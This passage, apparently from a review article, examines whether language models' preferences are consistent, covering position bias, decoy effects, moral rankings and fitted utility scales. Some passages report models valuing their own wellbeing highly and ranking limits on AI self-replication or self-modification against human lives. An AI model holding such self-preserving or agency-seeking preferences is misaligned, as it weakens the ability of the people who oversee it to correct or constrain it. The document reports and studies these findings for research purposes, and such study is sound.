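Differences between people can't explain it either, because each test involves one model and one customer description. The answers should be consistent on average even if they reflect a different traveller each time. Suppose half of the answers reflect a traveller who values the two flights at $400 and $460, and the other half reflect one who values them at $300 and $420. The average values are $350 and $440, a difference of $90, and the two travellers' own differences of $60 and $120 also average $90. Because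 the formula for r only adds and subtracts, it holds for the averages as long as the mix of travellers is the same for both types of question.

Errors that don't average to zero are a more plausible explanation. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite other recent work in which people have stable preferences but perceive values imprecisely, which biases their answers differently in different tasks. A language model might, for example, shift every price it gives for a single flight towards a typical fare. This would shrink the price differences between flights, and averaging wouldn't restore them. The model could then have consistent values that we can't recover from its prices without first correcting the bias.

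Language models are well suited to testing the noise explanation because an experimenter can ask one model the same question in hundreds of fresh sessions, which economists can rarely do with one person. If the model's errors are symmetric and its preference is stable, most of its choices and most of its valuations should favour the same option.

### Stated principles and particular choices

Economists also distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for gaps between the two in language models. They wrote 23 general questions about principles and paired each with choices in specific situations.

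GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It also chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five pedestrians. But it chose not to swerve when that meant hitting two people to save the five.

Gu and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a utilitarian principle to a rule against harming people. The choices are not contradictory, since someone can accept sacrificing one person for five and still refuse to sacrifice two. The model's explanation is harder to defend. It said swerving would actively harm two people who were not otherwise at risk, but the same objection applies when there is only one.

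Another example gives clearer evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4.1's stated principle was that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners. When it answered as "Peter", it chose a very attractive woman who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. When it answered as "Kate", with the same options but men instead of women, it chose the average-looking man with the higher income. Its explanation of Kate's choice cited compatibility and stability and did not mention gender, although the scenarios differed only in the people's names and genders. Still, the model may have been predicting what a typical woman would choose, in which case the example shows a stereotype rather than an unstable preference of its own.

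The share of answers that followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the specific situations for GPT-4.1, and by 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These averages include cases like the swerving car, where the answers can differ without contradiction. Gu and colleagues also conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. They base this on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistic that gives extra weight to changes from a near-certain answer. But they calculate it from the same percentages, so it gives no further evidence about either model's internal reasoning.

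They had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to most of the general questions, even though the prompts asked it to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much such neutrality matters. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. They used the answers to rank the values twice for each model, once by its stated preferences and once by its revealed preferences.

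When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the model answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and ignored those answers. Some of the apparent gap between what the model said and what it did therefore came from forcing it to rank values when it had no clear preference between them.

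Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well instead lowered the correlation to around zero or below, because many models then gave so few definite answers. The neutral answers could mean that the models had no preference, but they could equally reflect a tendency to avoid committing, which is a response-form bias.

Reminding the models of their stated preferences did not reliably make their choices more consistent with them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then followed their rankings more consistently, but many became less consistent, including the Claude models.

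The option to decline also affects experiments on which tasks models prefer. In a small exploratory experiment posted on an online forum, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from a list of 12, ranging from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus. When the models answered in free text, they often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, while a structured answer format forced them to pick one. In both formats, the models rated the same tasks above doing nothing and the same tasks below it, but the strength of their preferences sometimes differed considerably. With so few tasks and models, the result is only suggestive, and free text also gave the models more room to reason before choosing.

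### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking models about the same 5,144 situations, which covered everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts involving AI. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing any options.

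Of the 35 model configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, in each of the four collections of situations. The median configuration did so about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 also met all the conditions that Chetvergov and colleagues set in advance for statistical significance, coverage and consistency across the collections. Many of the other 18 configurations were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions and often failed to answer in the required format.

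Agreement was weaker when the models wrote their own answers. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked ten broad values, such as security, benevolence and self-direction, by how strongly each model expressed them. The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, 0.50 between those from choices and free answers, and 0.43 between those from ratings and free answers.

This does not necessarily mean that the models' values changed when they wrote freely. Another program has to identify the values a text expresses, and different programs give different results. The main one found no values in almost half of the free answers, while the alternatives found at least one in about 97% of them. No configuration had enough scored answers in all four collections to meet the study's own standard for this comparison.

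A free answer can also raise considerations that the listed responses don't mention. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it compared the responses in pairs, it always chose another one, regardless of the order in which they appeared. This is a clear preference reversal between rating and choosing. Its free answer then focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. This change of topic doesn't show that the model would have ranked the listed responses in yet another order.

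The models also chose between their own earlier answers and the listed responses. Scores ranged from −1 (always choosing the listed response) to +1 (always choosing their own answer), and a choice that changed with the order of the options scored 0. The median was 0.79, and all 17 configurations that gave enough usable data preferred their own answers. This may be because the listed responses in most of the situations were just two opposing actions, while a free answer can combine the advantages of both. Offering each model another model's free answer would test whether it prefers its own position or just a fuller reply.

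### Does a model know what decided its choice?

A model may have stable preferences but describe them badly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave for their choices with the reasons that best explained those choices. Four models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each drug, for example, had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also said which attribute mattered most to each choice.

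Freedman and Toni then estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, using an equation of the form

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which A is better than B on one attribute, each b is that attribute's weight, and b₀ is any general lean towards A. The decisive attribute, according to the equation, is the one that contributes most to the predicted choice.

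Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and it has no general lean. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety and one level better on durability, and they are equal on adherence. B's advantage is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the model should choose B about 73% of the time. Safety contributes most to that choice, even though efficacy has the largest weight. If the model chooses B but its explanation lists durability as the most important factor, the explanation doesn't match its behaviour.

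The equations predicted 80% of the models' choices in new problems, but the attribute the equations identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named it in fewer than 1% of cases.

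Many of the mismatches occurred in near ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most equally to the choice, the attribute the model named differed from the equation's top attribute 42% of the time. In the quarter where the top attribute was furthest ahead, they differed 11% of the time. In the policy problems, reasoning raised GPT-5-nano's match rate from 55% to 75%, but the reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B, a separately trained model, had a lower match rate than the original (46% compared with 66%).

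The equations fail to predict a fifth of the choices, so when an equation and a model's explanation disagree, the equation may be the one that is wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this in 314 such cases by removing one attribute and asking the model again. Removing the attribute that the equation had identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar results (60% and 31%). In simple comparisons like these, a model's past choices are therefore better than its own explanation for predicting what would change its choice.

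## Tests of option order, added options and cycles

A stable ranking should also hold up in tests that change neither the description of the options nor the way of asking. An experimenter can swap the order of two options, add a third that should not affect the choice between them, or compare three options in pairs and look for a cycle. Buchanan and Foster ran these tests on twelve models, using choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), a measure of risk. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

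### Six tests on portfolios

Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model fully meets the requirement.

| Test | Requirement | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have equal chances | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk has the better chance | 1.00 |
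| Transitivity | If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio that is worse than both others leaves their relative odds unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models never favoured a plainly worse portfolio, and they rarely chose in cycles. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and the other eleven models scored at least 0.96. A slight change in the prompt's wording lowered Gemma 2's score from 0.99 to 0.89.

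No model fully satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the added portfolio changes the odds between the first two by a factor of k, the score for that comparison is 2/(1 + k). A score of 0.92 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 to a factor of about 15. Even a factor of 15 need not change which of the two the model usually picks. If the odds in favour of one fall from 100:1 to about 7:1, the model still picks it over the other 87% of the time.

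The scores for the Claude and GPT models come from repeated sampling, so chance alone would lower them somewhat. Chance can't explain the highest and lowest scores, because both belong to open-weight models, whose probabilities Buchanan and Foster read directly.

### When position decides

In the reflexivity test, a model chooses between two copies of the same portfolio. Qwen 3 14B picks the first copy almost every time. Position bias only harms the investor when the options differ, so Buchanan and Foster also showed seven open-weight models pairs of different portfolios in both orders. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which meant its choice of portfolio changed with the order.

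| Type of pair | Position decides | Average logit gap between the portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return, the other a lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| The model's fitted utility is equal for both | 42% | 1.8 |

We would expect this if position adds a modest amount to one option's logit. For Qwen 3 14B, coming first added about 1.4 logits on average, which is enough to reverse a weak preference but not one with a gap of 6 logits.

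The table supports the idea that instability occurs between options that a model values almost equally. This instability is not noise, because the seven models produce the same logits every time they read the same prompt. Repeating the question would therefore return the same answer, and only swapping the options reveals the problem. The 14% is not negligible, because investors are most likely to want advice on pairs where a higher return comes with a higher risk.

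The order bias also varies, so an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option in one sample of portfolio pairs and the second in another. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), models chose among three products, and listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. The six models included GPT-5 and o3, which reason before they answer. Having the highest rating had a much larger effect, raising a product's chance of selection by 74 to 98 percentage points.

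### What an extra option changes

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B do badly on both the reflexivity and independence tests, which leads Buchanan and Foster to suggest that position bias also makes the odds of choosing one portfolio over another less stable when a third is added. Across all twelve models, though, the two scores are only weakly correlated, at about 0.24.

The strength of a model's preferences seems to explain more. A one-point increase in a portfolio's fitted utility adds 0.04 to its logit in Llama 3.1 8B and about 1.5 in Gemma 4. If an extra option shrinks every utility gap by a fifth, the odds will barely move in Llama but will move a lot in Gemma, though neither model's ranking changes. Ordering the seven open-weight models from weakest to strongest preferences also orders them from best to worst independence score, except for one neighbouring pair. When Buchanan and Foster trained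 three copies of a model to have the same risk attitude at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. A low score therefore partly reflects strong preferences, and Llama's high score partly reflects that it hardly has any.

Independence is not always a reasonable requirement, either. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Independence requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay equal, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips, and the car's share falls from a half to a third. It would be more sensible for the car to keep its half and the two buses to split the other half.

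*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found roughly this sensible behaviour in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. The tasks had correct answers, such as identifying what a bank customer is asking about. Choosing between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, Jev gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.66. If the odds between those two had stayed fixed, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer would have cut this to 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64.

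But the odds also changed without good reason. After Rajput and colleagues allowed for random variation between runs, adding a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. For Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, the factor was between 2 and 3, depending on the added option. These questions have correct answers, so sensitivity to the list of options is evidently not limited to preferences. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated this sensitivity, but Jev then picked the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

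### Decoys

The added portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test is worse than both of the others, so it gives no obvious reason to favour either, whereas a decoy is worse than only one of them. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 12% and a risk of 30%, portfolio B has a return of 6% and a risk of 15%, and a group of investors is evenly split between them. Portfolio C is then added as a decoy, with a return of 11% and a risk of 35%. It has a higher return than B, but hardly anyone should want it because it is worse than A on both counts. The decoy effect (or attraction effect) occurs if adding C draws investors towards A, so that the shares become, say, 60% for A, 37% for B and 3% for C.

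This violation is more serious than a change in the odds. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that no random utility model can produce it, because in these models adding an option never raises another option's share. Whenever A has the highest total of the three, it also has a higher total than B, so A can't win more often against two rivals than against one. A decoy effect therefore rules out both fixed values with random noise and a random mixture of fixed rankings.

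One explanation is that people judge options by their rank on each attribute. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this can produce the effect even when people consider the same attributes as before. In the example, A ranks first on return and second on risk, and B the reverse, so each has a rank total of 3. Adding the decoy, C, pushes B to third on return and raises its total to 4, while A's stays at 3, which breaks the tie in A's favour.

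*Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested language models for decoy effects by giving them a choice between two brands, then adding a third that was inferior to only one of them. Its results are weak evidence about current models. Recent evidence from Jev points against a decoy effect. When Rajput and colleagues added an option similar to the wrong answer, it took probability from the wrong answer and made the correct one relatively more likely, whereas a decoy effect would have strengthened the wrong answer. However, the added options were only similar to the wrong answer, not worse in every respect, and choosing from a bank's list of enquiry types is very different from choosing between products. A proper test on current models would add decoys like C to the portfolio pairs, once to favour A and once to favour B.

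### Rankings of moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for a ranking among options that, unlike portfolios, have no numbers to make ranking easy. Each of their short scenarios describes a breach of one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, a woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps. The model reads two scenarios and answers "1" or "2" to indicate which is morally worse.

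Wasson and colleagues compared seven principles, which form 21 pairs. They took the scenarios from an existing collection and used people's ratings to sort them into six levels of severity. At each level they presented every pair in both orders, which makes 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

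They then checked each set against three standards. A set meets the weak standard if the model follows a single ranking of the principles at least half the time in every pair. It meets the decisive standard if the model does so at least 90% of the time in every pair. It meets the third standard if the model's choices are consistent with drawing a ranking at random from several for each choice. For example, if a model always judges cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, every ranking it draws from must put cruelty above disloyalty. If it judges cruelty worse than disloyalty only half the time, the set fails the third standard but still meets the weak one.

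Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) met the weak standard, 8 (13%) met the decisive standard and 13 (22%) fitted a mixture of rankings. Six of the eight sets that met the decisive standard came from GPT-5.2.

These figures make the models look more erratic than they are, because a single cycle is enough for a set to fail. Each set contains 35 triples of principles, and in 15 of the 24 sets that failed the weak standard, only one triple was cyclic. Across all 60 sets, 39 of the 2,100 triples were cyclic, or just under 2%. Random choices would make a quarter of the triples cyclic, and only 0.24% of random sets would fit a single ranking.

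The order of presentation had a larger effect. Wasson and colleagues report that in 26 of 30 cases (87%), swapping the two scenarios in every pair changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its choices. That figure includes both trivial changes and total reversals, but we can tell them apart using the published rankings. In the nine cases where GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek gave a single ranking in both orders, at most 3 of the 21 comparisons changed. In the five such cases for Llama, Gemini and Grok, between 17 and 20 changed. At one level of severity, Gemini ranked physical care first and loyalty last in one order, and loyalty first and physical care last in the other.

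In those five cases the models were mostly choosing a position, yet they passed the transitivity test. If the pairs always follow a fixed list, so that X appears before Y and Z, and Y before Z, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking of X, Y, Z with no cycles. Reversing the order within every pair would reverse the ranking. Transitive choices are therefore weak evidence of a preference until someone has tested the pairs in both orders.

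### The aggregation artifact

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weak standard and the mixture standard. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. The averages alone might suggest that these models share a moral hierarchy.

An invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking. Each percentage is how often a model judges the first violation worse than the second.

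| Set | Cruelty over cheating | Cheating over disloyalty | Cruelty over disloyalty | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% | None (a cycle) |
| 2 | 90% | 20% | 90% | Cruelty, disloyalty, cheating |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 90% | Cheating, cruelty, disloyalty |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | Cruelty, cheating, disloyalty |

Averaging the results gives a clear ranking, but the model didn't follow it in any of the three sets. The same is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Wasson and colleagues say it is also true of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that GPT-5.2 followed its average ranking exactly at one level of severity, in both orders.

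They conclude that averaging created the structure rather than revealing it. This is clearly a danger when averaging questions about different things, such as killing cats and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. Averaging the two orders of the same question is easier to defend, because it cancels a bias towards a position, much as Huang's balanced yes/no questions did. Gemini's average ranking may reflect weak but real leanings that position had hidden. The published averages combine both kinds of averaging, so they can't show which explanation is right. A better test would average only the two orders at each level of severity, then check whether the six resulting rankings agree.

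Even a consistent ranking might not reflect a preference between the principles. At every level of severity, people had rated the breach of physical care as more serious than the breach of loyalty. A model that judged only how bad each scenario was would rank physical care above loyalty without having any view about which principle matters more.

### Why choices about money look tidier

Some of the contrast between portfolios and morals comes from the scoring. Buchanan and Foster report the share of triples that are consistent, while Wasson and colleagues count a set as consistent only if all 35 of its triples are. Buchanan and Foster also cancel the effect of position before they test for cycles, which Wasson and colleagues deliberately do not. With the same scoring, the gap in transitivity would be much narrower.

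The numbers in the prompt probably help too. A simple formula, expected return minus a penalty for risk, accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the seven open-weight models. A model that follows any such formula gives each portfolio the same value whatever the alternative, so its choices cannot form cycles. With moral scenarios, each pairing can bring up a different consideration, such as cruelty to animals when the alternative is graffiti, or abuse of power when it is cheating. Inconsistency doesn't require moral subject matter, since Chawla and colleagues found inconsistent rankings even when models compared the populations of cities without being given the figures.

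The strength of a preference also affects how stable choices are. With an average gap of 4.2 logits, as in the portfolio trade-offs, a model chooses the favoured option more than 98% of the time. Few of the moral sets had preferences nearly that strong throughout. When two portfolios had equal fitted utility, position decided 42% of the choices, so choices about money also become erratic when the preference is weak. Pairing a very serious moral violation with a trivial one should make the models' moral choices steadier.

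Both experiments read the first token of an immediate answer, so this method cannot explain the contrast. It may, however, have made the models look less stable in both.

Choices about money are also consistent only while the form of the question stays the same. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, recommended the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversal in people.

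### Models that reason first

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without reasoning on four requirements of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. To satisfy completeness, a model had to give the same answer when the options changed places. To test transitivity, the study had models compare three options in pairs. Some sets of options were about money and others about morals, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death. For continuity, a model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10. The chance of winning $30 rose in steps of five percentage points, and the model was supposed to switch to the gamble only once.

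The fourth requirement, also called independence, is that mixing each of two gambles with the same third outcome should not change which one is better. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if it gets $10 otherwise in both cases. This requirement has nothing to do with adding options to a list.

Models that reasoned before answering met these requirements more often, across several families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". That seems too strong, because Buchanan and Foster's twelve models also answered without reasoning, and none ever favoured a plainly worse portfolio.

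Tak and colleagues also told the models to maximise their monetary gain in the tests of continuity and independence. A model can pass these tests by doing the arithmetic correctly, so they measure how well it pursues a goal it was given. The questions about completeness and transitivity often specified no goal, so they reveal more about the models' own preferences. When Qwen3-8B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, its reasoning went back and forth over whether an AI can prefer anything, and so whether "indifferent" might be the right answer.

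Reasoning did not make every valuation sensible. Qwen3-4B gave a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of the usual human pattern. The bonus it required for waiting to receive money also shrank as the delay grew, though this did not happen with the larger Qwen3-8B.

Writing out an argument doesn't reliably remove position bias either. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models, of 8 or 9 billion parameters, to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The bias grew in all four, and by more than the strength of their preferences did. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.2 logits to 2.6, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. The size of these figures is hard to interpret, because a model that has just argued for one option will give that option's letter a very high logit. The result also may not carry over to large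 models that developers have trained to reason, since these small models were only following an instruction to explain themselves. The moral comparisons still need to be repeated on those large models with reasoning switched on, with final answers counted over many runs and results reported separately for each order.

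## Fitted utility scales and the task around the question

The tests of order, added options and cycles look for conflicts among a few choices at a time. Researchers can also collect thousands of a model's choices and look for a single set of values that accounts for all of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and concluded that large language models have coherent value systems. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, fitted values separately for models writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and found that the values depended on the task.

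### How choices become a scale

The method comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who describes it in *The Measurement of Value*. It is a random utility model like the one behind softmax, except that the disturbances follow a normal distribution. Each option has an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, which is wider for an ambiguous option. The probability of choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) / √(σX² + σY²))

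where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A model might prefer a cure for Alzheimer's disease to $10,000 in 84% of comparisons, and $10,000 to a kayak in 69%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can give each outcome a variance of one half, so the square root equals 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the cure is 1 unit above the money and the money is half a unit above the kayak. If we put the kayak at 0, the money is at 0.5 and the cure at 1.5.

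The third comparison tests the scale, which predicts that the cure should be chosen over the kayak Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the time. If it is, one set of values fits all three percentages. If the cure is chosen only 75% of the time, no set of values with these spreads can match all three, and dividing the error evenly gives predictions of 77%, 59% and 83%. In practice researchers fit the spreads too, which could make the scale match three inconsistent percentages, but not thousands of them.

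Putting the kayak at 0 was arbitrary, because only the gaps affect the choices, as with logits.

### The claim that coherence grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They gave the model two at a time, described as observations about the world, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They also presented the options in both orders and combined the answers.

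Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles in their choices, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples cyclic in the largest models. The fitted scale also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

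Part of this trend may be that larger models are more decisive. A small model can look incoherent when it is only indifferent between the outcomes. If a model values three outcomes equally, its choices between pairs of them will form a cycle a quarter of the time, even though its values never change. These cycles disappear as the gaps between its values widen.

Combining the two orders also affects what the scale can show. Even the best models sometimes picked A, or sometimes B, whichever outcome it labelled. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt demands an answer, because the scale fitted better after they averaged the orders. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a weak preference and a stronger bias towards one letter, since it cancels the bias in either case. (It can also create a ranking that the model never follows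 in any one version, as in the moral comparisons by Wasson and colleagues.)

The scale passed several checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed their capitalization, spacing and punctuation, added typing errors, rephrased them and replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue. They also put the questions after a long software-repair task. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another.

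None of these checks made the choice part of the model's task. In the software test, the model fixed a bug and was then asked an unrelated question about saving a child or a model's weights. A strong correlation is also easy to get when the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, even if outcomes with similar values swap ranks.

### The same choices inside five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of a writing task. They added a line before the question telling the model what it was writing, and a line after the options telling it to reason within that task before choosing. The model could write up to 768 tokens and then had to answer A or B. In a fifth context, called neutral, it received only the question.

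They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first experiment used a list of 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. Each model compared every pair ten times in each order in each of the five contexts, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The two experiments together produced more than 1.2 million choices.

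The overall order of the 50 outcomes was similar in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This leaves more room for movement than it may seem to. The rank correlation is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outcomes and D is the sum of their squared changes in rank. With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, D is about 833, or roughly 17 per outcome, so a typical outcome moves by about four places.

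On average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of contexts by more than chance would explain. Five contexts make ten pairs, so each outcome was compared ten times. When each comparison is counted separately, 22% of the changes were significant.

By this count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33% of changes significant, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 12%. Yet outcomes moved an average of 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers probably varied less between runs, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. The percentages therefore don't show that more capable models have less stable preferences.

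Changing the task mattered much more than rewording it. In the country experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a change of task significantly altered the choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for a paraphrase and 5% for a change of temperature, which is about what chance alone would produce. But the paraphrases were mild. One replaced "writing" a Reddit post with "composing" one. So the result doesn't show that the task matters more than stronger rewordings, such as a switch from gains to losses or from an individual to a majority wording of the threshold vote.

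### Why the bare question is also a context

The neutral ranking was the second most unusual of the five. By our averages of the published figures for each context, outcomes moved 3.0 places between Reddit and the other contexts, 2.7 between neutral and the others, and about 2.3 for each of the remaining three. If the neutral version gave the model's real opinion and the other four distorted it, we might instead expect the neutral ranking to lie somewhere in the middle.

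The results for countries were similar. An earlier audit, which asked GPT-4o mini bare questions, had concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North. Compared with their own averages, all five models in the new experiment favoured the North more under the neutral prompt and less when writing a video script. On the four subjective traits, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries varied by 1.9 places across contexts.

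A bare question still has a style and an apparent purpose. The models answered such questions in formal prose, much like a school essay, and hedged more than in any other context. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that people have no universal scale of value either, and can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", which may come from their goals or current state. Someone who asks whether Peru or Japan has the more interesting culture might be planning a holiday or choosing an essay topic, and if the prompt doesn't state the purpose, the model has to supply one.

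### Which outcomes move most

The table averages the results over all five models and all ten pairs of contexts.

| Domain | Number of outcomes | Average change in rank | Changes beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 9 | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life | 14 | 2.9 places | 24% |
| Self-preservation | 4 | 2.7 places | 22% |
| AI agency | 6 | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 11 | 2.1 places | 20% |
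| World events | 6 | 1.4 places | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues attribute the differences to how objective each domain is. Another explanation is that some domains contain more near ties. Each outcome about human life is one death averted, or one healthy year of life added, in one of seven world regions. A model that valued people equally everywhere would be almost indifferent between the regions, and a slight push would reorder them. World events include a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no plausible push would reverse the ranking of those two. We should therefore expect some instability about human life from a model without strong regional favourites.

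Preferences about self-preservation are only slightly less stable than those about AI agency or money. In three of the five models, the four self-preservation outcomes stayed in the same order in every context, so they moved only relative to outcomes from other domains.

Some of those movements are important. For example, one outcome in the AI agency domain is that an AI system cannot replicate or modify itself. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this outcome above averting one death in a given region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

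### Two meanings of an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the amount of one good that has the same value on a fitted scale as a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that, on the scale fitted to GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and the model's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

To calculate these rates, they asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve to the utilities:

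U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the quantity, and a and b are constants for that good. The exchange rate between two goods is the pair of quantities at which their curves have the same height. The choice of zero doesn't affect the rate, because adding a constant to every utility shifts both curves equally.

These rates can still make a weak preference look strong. If two goods have the same slope, a, and their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate is exp(g/a). With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.46 for g, the rate is about ten lives to one. But with the spreads used in the kayak example, a gap of 0.46 means that the model would choose one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 68% of the time. The rate is so large because the curve is nearly flat, which means that the number of lives at stake hardly affects the model's choices.

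The prompt also leaves room for inference, because its question is about the state of the world that each observation implies. News of lives saved in one country may imply something different from the same news about another.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated their exchange rates differently. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, divided one outcome's utility by another's, and ignored the sign. For each pair of outcomes, they compared the largest of the five contexts' ratios with the smallest. The median shift was 2.47-fold, averaged over the models. The typical shift between two contexts, rather than between the most extreme of the five, was 1.55-fold.

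Ratios do have the advantage of staying the same if a model is simply more decisive in one context, since all its utilities stretch by the same factor. But they depend on where zero is, and become unstable when the denominator is close to it. Suppose averting a death has a utility of 2 in two contexts, while receiving $1 has a utility of 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The ratio doubles from 10 to 20, although the utility of the dollar has fallen by only 0.1. If we put zero one unit lower, at some minor debt, the same utilities become 3, 1.2 and 1.1, and the ratio rises only from 2.5 to 2.7.

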